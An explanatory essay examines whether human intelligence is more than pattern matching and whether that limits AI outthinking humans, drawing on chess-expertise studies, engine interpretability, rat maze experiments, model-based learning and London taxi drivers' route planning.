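# Is biological intelligence more than fast retrieval and pattern matching, and does the difference limit whether AI could outthink humans?

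## The claim, its terms and the form of the argument

Biological intelligence is the ability of people and other animals to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to give machines similar abilities. Their best-known products are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually receive further training by trial and error on tasks. The progress of these systems has made an old dispute matter in practice. One side holds that human thinking depends on having a body, on other people and on living in the world, that no amount of matching patterns in stored data can replace these, and that AI will therefore not outthink people in every area. Opponents reply that much of human thinking is itself pattern matching, or that machines can reach the same results in a different way.

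### The claim as its defenders put it

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, and Rodger, a biologist, argue that it is a category error to compare AI with human intelligence as though the two competed on the same terms. Commentators usually ask whether a machine can write an essay, pass an exam or diagnose a disease as well as a person can. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger object that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a single person is the wrong unit of comparison. Scientists, for example, depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and on a language that earlier generations refined over thousands of years. Infants start learning through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and these early experiences ground later abstract reasoning. Language models, they argue, process information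 in isolation and learn correlations in text. That text also underrepresents most languages, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 that people speak.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give a more detailed list. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find a difference, or "fault line", at each:

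- Grounding: people begin from sights, sounds and social cues, language models from text, so that a threat may pass for a neutral remark in a transcript.
- Parsing: people see objects, agents and intentions, whereas a language model's input is text cut mechanically into short strings of characters.
- Experience: people remember particular events and expect solid things to stay solid; models have associations between words.
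- Motivation: emotions and goals steer human thinking, and a model has none of its own.
- Causality: people reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise, models from correlations.
- Metacognition: people notice that they are unsure and can withhold judgment, while a model must produce something.
- Value: a human judgment carries commitments and consequences for the person who makes it.

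The list is based on a view of text generation as a random walk, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. On this view, nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones, and a larger model only estimates the probabilities better.

Some of the seven differences are plain from how developers build language models, such as having no childhood and no reputation to lose. Others, such as having no causal reasoning and no internal signal of uncertainty, are claims about what training happens to produce. The random-walk picture cannot settle those claims, because a system that emits one word at a time may do a great deal of computing before each word. People who stress the body also disagree about what else is missing. Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that the highest human achievements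 need language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that today's chatbots fall short only in embodiment and, apparently, awareness. They therefore credit chatbots with the inference that Quattrociocchi and colleagues say is missing.

### Recognition, search and models of the world

Herbert Simon (1992), one of the founders of AI research, argued that intuition, which seems the least mechanical part of human thinking, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagined a cook whose friends regard her as an expert. When one of them asks how long a dish should stay in the oven, she answers at once and adds that she has no rules for such things, only intuition and experience. On his account, the situation supplies a cue, the cue gives her access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Her inability to explain herself is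 little evidence against this, since nobody can list the features by which they recognise a friend's face either.

Her kitchen can also illustrate four things that people in this dispute tend to confuse. *Retrieval* is looking up a stored answer. She has baked this lasagne before and remembers that it took 45 minutes. *Pattern matching* is answering by similarity to stored cases, without working out anything new step by step. When a guest brings an unfamiliar dish that looks much like her moussaka, she says it needs an hour. *Search*, or planning, is trying out possible steps and their consequences before acting. If dinner is at eight and the oven holds one dish at a time, she can go through the possible orders in her head and reject those that leave the fish cold. A *world model* is an internal representation of how a situation works that predicts the results of actions, including ones never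 tried. She knows that heat enters food from the outside, so she can predict that a lasagne twice as deep will burn on top before the middle is hot, though she has never made one.

Search and world models often go together, because a searcher has to find out where each step leads. But a searcher can also do this without a model, by taking the step and looking at the result. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, some people plan in their heads, while others move a disk and look before choosing the next move. Simon pointed to working programs of both kinds. He also thought expertise involved more than recognition. A cook makes a better meal with time to plan, and a chess master combines recognition with calculation. The relative importance of recognition and calculation remained in dispute. Gobet, a researcher on expertise, found empirical weaknesses in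 both Simon's theory and that of his opponent, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026; first posted in December 2025) extends the idea from intuition to deliberate thought. A four-year-old can learn to pick out cats from three or four labelled photographs. Chang's explanation is that after four years of looking, the child already remembers patterns such as fur, tails and ways of moving, so the label only has to attach to an existing cluster of them. Ten photographs may not be enough to learn to recognise a pangolin, an animal the child has never seen. A few examples can also abruptly change how a language model responds. Chang showed several leading models two sums in which the minus sign meant plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), and all of them then answered 11 to 8 − 3. On this view, deliberation means coordinating stored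 patterns, which involves recruiting the relevant ones, checking them, keeping track of conclusions and deciding when to stop. Chang thinks that language models have the stored patterns but lack a coordinator, and that engineers can add one.

This is thin evidence about people. The cat story is an illustration with no experiment on children behind it, and the fact that a model easily adopts a new rule for the minus sign does not show that human deliberation works the same way. Chang also accepts that coordination cannot supply patterns that were never learned, or physical grounding that requires embodied experience. But the paper does undermine the word "mere" in "mere pattern matching", because a large store of patterns may be what makes quick learning possible.

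### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the basic training with an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he… The network must give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which should be high for "deserved" and "expected" and very low for "apocalypse". A separate program compares the network's guess with the word that came next, computes which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts them. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

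Researchers disagree about what the network acquires during training. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that predicting text really well requires a world model and that training produces one. She also quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who say that no system trained on language alone will ever come near human intelligence. Mitchell leans towards the sceptics. She argues that people are curious, intervene in the world and care what happens to them, and that whatever world models language models may have are "not like ours." The training task leaves the question open, because retrieval, pattern matching and a world model would all help predict the next word.

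After pre-training comes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. Sometimes the rewards come from people who rate its answers. For mathematics and computer code, a program can check whether an answer is right, and training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever produced right answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models optimise for fit with a body of text and not for correctness, which is a fair description of pre-training but not of training that rewards correct answers.

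Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The safety report illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers straight away gives "sugar cube", with a strained justification. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks each against the riddle, and settles on the coffee bean. This is a small-scale search in words, by the definition above. Chang calls such chains fluent simulations of deliberation, and they can go wrong by wandering or repeating themselves. Still, in this example the model reached a better answer by comparing alternatives and rejecting some.

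### Outthinking whom, and at what?

To outthink people is to reach better answers or plans than they do. A claim that AI could do this must specify the domain, which may be a single one or every one ("across the board"), and the opponent, which may be an ordinary person, the best expert, or humanity working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that beats large groups of experts in virtually every domain. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is not an ASI because it excels in only one domain. The report's rough standard for the human side is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem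 for ten years with the technology of 2010. The technology is fixed at a date because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off humanity could win any contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim is about humanity as a whole, so a machine that could outthink any single person would not refute it. Individuals can take little comfort from the claim, because a machine might outthink them at work every day while humanity as a whole stayed ahead.

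In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, takes its definition of the second form from the book: many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes the third, a quality superintelligence, as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Speed and numbers require no new kind of thinking, so showing that machines think no more deeply than people would not rule out the first two forms. But if a machine lacks an ability that a task needs, running it a thousand times faster will not supply that ability.

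Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems and say that these grow with computing power. A language model can take in several books within seconds, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Engineers can also copy the model exactly, including everything it has learned, so that many copies can pool their experience. But they caution that watching a record of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning how to decide. They also report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. Machines don't have that limit, so on this argument they may never need such abstractions and so may never develop them. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether training on human writing makes up for this.

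### The argument in steps

Let X be some feature of human thinking and D a domain, such as mathematics or running a business. The argument then goes:

1. Humans have X.
2. AI lacks X.
3. Doing better than humans in D requires X.
4. So AI cannot outthink humans in D.

Several things can stand in for X. *Embodiment* means that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts. *Social learning* is gaining knowledge or skill from other individuals, and *cumulative culture* is knowledge that generations have improved beyond what one individual could invent. *Experience* is what someone learns from the consequences of their own actions in the world, rather than from other people's records. *Learning efficiency* is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice.

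Defenders of the claim spend most of their effort on step 1, but the conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. If step 3 is false, the argument fails even if step 1 is true. For example, people learn multiplication from teachers, often after counting on their fingers. A pocket calculator has no fingers and never had a teacher, yet it multiplies faster and more reliably than anyone. In this case steps 1 and 2 are true, but the conclusion is false because multiplying well doesn't require what people bring to it. The calculator outperforms people at multiplication even though people with fingers and teachers built it.

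Quattrociocchi and colleagues nearly concede the point. Their main worry is that users will accept fluent answers without judging them, and they say this harm persists even when the answers are accurate. A machine could then differ from people at all seven stages and still be right more often than they are.

One way to avoid step 3 is to call the comparison between human and machine intelligence a category error, and so deny that it makes sense. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues in general terms that the idea of AGI presupposes that intelligence is one quantity on a common scale, whatever material realises it, and that machines with the computing capacity of a brain would still differ from people in interpretation and in social and moral life. But a comparison within one domain doesn't require a single quantity of intelligence. In mathematics, for example, whether a proof is valid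 doesn't depend on who found it. And if the comparison were senseless, the claim that AI will never surpass us would be as empty as the claim that it soon will. The objection is stronger against claims about every domain at once, because somebody must decide which activities count, and because in some of them, such as making a promise or taking part in a community's moral arguments, who does the activity may matter as well as the result.

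Three replies remain. The first is that AI already has X. A model that learns from whether its own attempts at a mathematics problem succeeded has something like a narrow form of experience. The second is that AI can acquire X, since step 2 describes present machines but the "cannot" in step 4 also covers future ones. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), for example, starts from the same social view of intelligence as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger and asks what social infrastructure a far more powerful intelligence will need. Running many AI systems would not by itself make them social in the relevant sense. By the definition in *Superminds Test* (2026), a group is collectively intelligent only when its joint result beats the best that any member achieves alone, and agents that never read one another's output are just separate agents. The third reply is that AI reaches the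 result without X, as a calculator does. Evidence for this reply is the easiest to recognise, because a better result is enough, however the machine produced it. Showing that AI has or has acquired X requires a test that can distinguish X from a good imitation.

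## Chess masters: recognising positions and calculating moves

The most precise measurements of how much of expert thought is recognition come from chess. Psychologists have studied chess masters since the 1940s, and serious players have ratings, usually on the Elo scale, based on their results against other rated players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.

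### Five seconds in front of the board

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess masters and weaker players differ in choosing moves. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports his finding that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked no further ahead. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players worked out the consequences of bad ones. The difference in memory was much larger. After seeing a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds, masters and grandmasters could put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares, while players below master level did far worse.

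Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After one look at positions with about 25 pieces, the master replaced an average of 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions, the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and playing strength made no difference. The master's advantage therefore did not come from a better memory in general.

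Chase and Simon proposed that a master stores familiar groups of pieces as single units, or "chunks", much as a reader remembers a word and not its letters. A typical chunk is a castled king behind its row of pawns. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the players putting the pieces down. The players placed pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces within a burst usually defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour, while pieces on either side of a pause were related little more than chance would predict. The master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used computer simulations to estimate that a master needs about 50,000 chunks, but the psychologist Dennis Holding thought this figure was too high.

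Within a second, the master recognised four of the nine calmer positions as coming from particular games, but he remembered those four hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%). Matching the familiar parts of a position helped him, while retrieving the whole position from memory added almost nothing.

The study tested only three players, and one result went against the theory. If everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks, the master should have recalled bigger chunks than the beginner but not more of them, yet he recalled 7.7 to the beginner's 5.3. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. For the dispute about intelligence, it matters more that remembering a position is different from finding a good move in it.

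### What blitz can and cannot show

In Chase and Simon's theory, recognition supplies promising moves, which the player then has to check. Researchers have since argued about how much the checking adds.

If recognition is fast and search is slow, limiting players' time should show how well they play by recognition alone. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) applied this idea to three samples of blitz tournaments, in which a game lasts five minutes, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Shortening the time also reduced the differences between players, though less among the strongest.

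The 81% figure describes differences between players, not the share of chess skill that comes from recognition. If slow thought added exactly 300 points to everybody's play, blitz results would still predict ratings perfectly. The correlation would also be high if the players who recognise the most patterns were the best calculators too, which is likely, since both skills grow with practice. Nor does a five-minute limit rule out calculation. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes that assumption and reports that calculation becomes more accurate with expertise. Burns also called search "undoubtedly important".

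Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Garry Kasparov's play against about half a dozen other grandmasters at once, which left him little time to look ahead in any one game. They found that he played only slightly worse than in tournaments. His strength fell by about 100 Elo points, which would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth. With that gap, the unhurried Kasparov would score about 64% against the hurried one. This is strong evidence that recognition accounts for most of a grandmaster's skill, and also that thinking time decides who is champion.

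Holding, by contrast, argued that strong players search differently from weak ones. To test this, Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment on choosing a move and found that masters differed from weak players in more ways than de Groot had seen. Some of the differences supported Holding and others supported recognition. Chabris and Hearst then used grandmasters' errors in rapid and blindfold games to argue that search matters more than Simon and his colleagues had allowed. Gobet (2003) disputed this in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, because the recognition theory had always included selective search. By this stage the two camps agreed that masters use both recognition and search, but disagreed about how much each contributes, which chess records could not settle.

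### Counting the moves ahead

Chess is too complicated for researchers to work out from a person's moves how far ahead that person looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

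The researchers wrote a program that imitates a human player. It gives each position a quick score by counting features such as three pieces in a row. It then explores the most promising continuation, updates the first score to reflect the position after the opponent's best reply, and repeats this, dropping branches that look bad. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do. For each participant, the researchers found the settings that best reproduced that person's choices. The program then predicted about 41% of the person's moves in games that had not been used to fit it, and the squares it examined resembled those the player looked at.

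Thirty people played for five sessions and gained about 90 rating points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The players' quick scoring of positions did not improve, perhaps because they started with sensible ideas about it. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning, oversights and scoring all improved over 100 games.

The estimated depth of four to six moves comes from the model and is higher than players reported. The increase with practice is more reliable than the depth estimate, because it also appeared when the model was changed. But practising a small game for a few hours is very different from playing chess for ten years. Better players also reconstructed the relevant features of a position more accurately from memory. van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that someone who takes in each position faster can examine more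 of them in the same time. If so, better recognition is part of the reason for deeper search, and the two are not entirely competing explanations of expertise.

### How a chess engine combines the two

Chess programs, called engines, have always had the same two parts. An evaluation function scores a position, and a search function looks ahead (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Alan Turing was combining them in the early 1950s. Suppose White can capture a knight, which leads to a position scoring +3 for White, or make a quiet move, which leads to +1. The engine looks one move further and finds that Black can answer the capture by winning White's queen, which brings the score to −6, while Black's best reply to the quiet move leaves +0.5. The engine plays the quiet move because its rule is to choose the move with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov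 in 1997, applied this rule with chess knowledge that people had programmed.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no such knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. The search uses the probabilities to select which moves to explore and the predictions to evaluate the positions they lead to. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type, learns from its own search. Leela plays against itself and chooses the move that the search visited most often. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's results and its prediction comes closer to how the game ended. Chase and Simon had described human practice in much the same way, saying that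 players come to see what they once had to work out slowly and consciously.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far this compression can go. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, with a one-pawn lead counting as 59%. A transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models, learned to predict these estimates using 270 million adjustable weights. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without trying out any continuation.

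In blitz against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It had not memorised its answers, since new games soon reach positions nobody has played before. It also solved 95% of 10,000 test puzzles, though only about 1% of their starting positions were in its training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

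A tournament between programs shows what explicit search still adds. These ratings are comparable with one another but not with the one against people:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | (none) |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | (not tested) | 2935 |

The transformer also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it had no plan. In a position with several forced wins, it gave all of them the top score and could switch from one to another at every move. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose in such positions.

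### Looking ahead without an explicit search

A chess network that plays well without search might only be very good at matching patterns. To test this, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network on its own in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network only compared the current position with stored ones, information about h4 would have no special role in its choice of the knight move.

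The researchers ran the network on a slightly changed position and copied its internal values for a single square into the run on the original position. Changing the values for the square of the future move (h4 in the example) lowered the probability the network gave the right move far more than changing those for almost any other square. The average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. They also found a part of the network that carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting just one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program could also read the player's second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

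Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that made look-ahead likely. From 900,000, they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Their results are therefore evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, not that it always does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

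So the line between pattern matching and search is less clear than the definitions suggest. Training that rewarded only good predictions produced a network that works out some consequences before it answers. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot compute for longer on a harder position. Its learned tendencies can also override its calculations. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would play if its processing stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Most of these needed a sacrifice, and the network usually ended up choosing a quiet move. When they weakened its learned tendency towards safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

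*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White could checkmate in one move, but a newer Leela network gave the mating move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. The paper traces the mistake to the weight the network gave to a pawn's role in defence. A beginner who tried every check would have found the mate, and so would even the shallowest explicit search.

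### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If engines only recognised what masters recognise and then calculated faster, masters could learn little from them except individual moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas in AlphaZero that people do not have. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with continuations that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal values z along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step (v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻), using as few components as possible. They called such a direction a concept, and kept it only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones.

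Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. One improved from none of 12 to five of 12, while the one who started best hardly changed.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn immediately attacks it, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's cover, so White can soundly give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. One grandmaster called a related idea useful but "not natural".

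The experiment is small and has no comparison group. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, and the champions may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although players at their level look for those anyway. Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. Its results tentatively suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation contains knowledge that human players had missed for centuries. That knowledge was within human ability, since the champions picked up some of it from a few dozen examples.

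AlphaZero needed far more practice than that. The version that Ruoss and colleagues tested had trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. AlphaZero had no teacher, books or body, and it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. These concepts can therefore be learned without teaching, although people learn them much faster with it.

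Machines have overtaken people at both recognising chess positions and calculating moves. They examine far more positions than people do, and a neural network can play at grandmaster level without the deliberate calculation that human grandmasters add to recognition. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. The best human ratings are below 2900, although people and engines are rated in separate pools. The argument therefore fails at step 3 for chess, because machines can outplay human masters without learning the way people must to reach that level.

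### How special is chess?

Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the result is clear. A program can therefore predict exactly how each move will change the board and practise millions of times without risk.

Learning by self-play can also work when players cannot see everything. Plaat notes that it brought breakthroughs in poker, where players hide their cards, and in StarCraft, a video game where players see only part of the map. But these games still have fixed rules and a clear result, and a computer can play them as many times as needed. The objection therefore still holds where practice is slow, expensive or impossible to simulate, or where people disagree about what counts as winning.

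Skill at chess does not bring skill at other tasks. Leela cannot write a letter, and conversely, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words. A chess engine also never has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. Its victories are good evidence that a machine can outthink people in one domain without learning as they do, but weak evidence about whether a machine could outthink them in all domains at once.

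## Finding new routes: rats, taxi drivers and a network trained on taxi trips

Unlike a chess engine, which starts with the rules, an animal in an unfamiliar place has to find out where the paths lead. It might store a set of responses, such as turning left at the second corner, each tied to the spot where it worked before. Or it might store a map, a world model of the place from which it can work out routes. On a familiar route, both produce the same behaviour. They produce different behaviour when the food moves, a door locks or a driver misses a turning, because the old responses then fail, while an animal with a map can plan another way without more practice. Experiments can therefore test whether an animal is doing more than pattern matching by changing something and seeing whether it still succeeds.

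### Rats that learned without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a rat learned a maze by connecting stimuli to responses. In their view, food strengthened the connection between the sight of a junction and the turn that led to it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* mentions a favourite comparison of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account left out much of what a rat learns.

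In 1930 Tolman and his colleague Honzik published the best-known experiment against it. They ran three groups of rats through a maze and counted each day's wrong turns. *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure from Macmillan, shows the resulting curves. Rats that found food at the end from day 1 made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food kept making many. The third group found food only from day 11, and on day 12 its errors dropped sharply. If learning needed a reward, these rats should have started from scratch on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman's explanation was that they had learned as much as the fed rats all along and that food only made them show it. Tolman called this latent learning.

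Stimulus-response theorists had two answers to these experiments. The first is that the unfed rats may have been rewarded in some other way, such as by getting out of the maze. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, therefore disputes the common claim that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reward. The second comes from Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that he treated the strength of a habit and the incentive to act on it as separate quantities, so food on day 11 could have raised the rats' incentive to use habits they had already formed. On either account, the rats had learned something useful before they had much reason to show it. But neither these accounts nor the error curves show that the rats had learned a map, since a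 rat with a collection of weak habits about dead ends would also improve quickly.

### The shortcut that few could repeat

Tolman argued for the map in a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", based partly on an experiment with a sunburst maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the procedure and collects the attempts to repeat it. Tolman and two colleagues taught 56 rats to reach food by a winding route, then blocked that route and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from the same platform. One of the new paths led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one, and nine took the next most popular.

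The result became a textbook classic, but most later attempts failed to reproduce it. Across 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original, animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the one they had learned, which is what a stored response would produce. In the successful studies with people, the participants were heading for a visible cue. Tolman's rats also had a lamp behind the food, though a lamp rarely guided animals' choices in later experiments. Duvelle and Grieves could not find a difference in method that explains why his rats did so much better. They call the experiment "a poor standalone demonstration of map-based navigation", so the case for maps must rest on other evidence.

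### A stored value or a plan

Researchers now frame the old dispute as one between two ways to learn from reward. A *model-free* learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and raises it when the action turns out better than expected. A *model-based* learner keeps a model of where actions lead and uses it to calculate their values when it has to choose. In these terms, a chess network that scores moves without trying them out relies on stored values, while an engine that searches ahead is planning.

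In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that separates the two. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The player then picks one of the two options in that pair, which may pay out money. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

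Suppose that everything has a value of 0.5, and that the player chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner moves the value of A part of the way towards the reward of 1. If it moves 40% of the way, A is now worth 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 while B is still worth 0.5, so the learner chooses A again. A model-based learner credits the win to blue, whose value rises to 0.7, and then works out what each symbol is worth:

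- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It switches to B, the symbol that usually leads to blue, although it has just won with A.

Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, as model-free learning predicts, but this tendency was weaker when the win had followed an unlikely transition, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of both methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planning. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning alone, also reflected both stored values and values computed by planning.

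These percentages don't measure how much people plan in general. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning doesn't improve results in this game, so players had little to gain from the effort. Still, educated adults who could have planned every choice often chose based on the last reward, as the stimulus-response school claimed rats do.

### Reading a rat's route before it runs

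Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, provide more direct evidence of maps. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. Sometimes a resting rat's place cells fire in rapid sequence, as though the animal were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay, and they can work out the path from the order in which the cells fire.

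*Wandering tales* describes an experiment in which rats explored an open arena with 36 locations, one of which held a reward. The rats could return to the reward from randomly chosen places by routes they had never taken, which stored turns cannot explain. Before such runs, replay often traced the path the rat was about to take, although *The content of hippocampal "replay"* notes that the match was loose. Many runs followed the whole replayed path, some reached the same place another way, and a few never overlapped with it. In another task, where rats had to alternate between two goals, *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* found that replay on correct trials represented the coming journey more than the previous one.

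None of this proves that a rat compares several routes and picks the best. Replay may also serve other purposes, such as keeping the map up to date. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* analysed recordings from a four-room maze whose doors locked halfway through the experiment. After replay at a newly locked door, some neurons began to fire at places where they had not fired before, revising the animal's map to suit the changed maze.

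A neural network can also use simulated routes to decide where to go. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares replay in rats with an artificial agent that stands still and simulates routes before it moves. The researchers designed the agent to stand still while simulating, so that part of the resemblance is not a finding.

### How taxi drivers plan a route

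To get a licence, London taxi drivers must memorise the streets within six miles of Charing Cross and plan routes without navigation aids. In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) asked 43 drivers to call out the streets between pairs of places, as they would in their licence examination. The street network has more than 26,000 streets, yet the drivers took an average of 1.8 seconds to get from one street name to the next.

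A trip of 30 streets with two choices at each junction allows more than a billion sequences, too many for anyone to compare. The remaining distance hardly affected drivers' timing, though a longer remaining route should have slowed them if they were searching street by street. The boundaries of neighbourhoods such as Soho and Mayfair did affect their timing, which suggests that drivers choose districts first and fill in the streets afterwards.

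In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, a second analysis, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and colleagues (2025) studied the pause before drivers named the first street. They found that drivers used this time to settle the most complex junctions, even those far along the route, and then named the remaining streets faster. In *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies for expertly navigating their city's streets* (2025), the Champalimaud Foundation cites the finding as evidence that brains are nothing like computers and that trained neural networks may never be as efficient. Those claims go well beyond what a timing study of human drivers can show, and route-finding software also commonly divides maps into regions to shorten the search.
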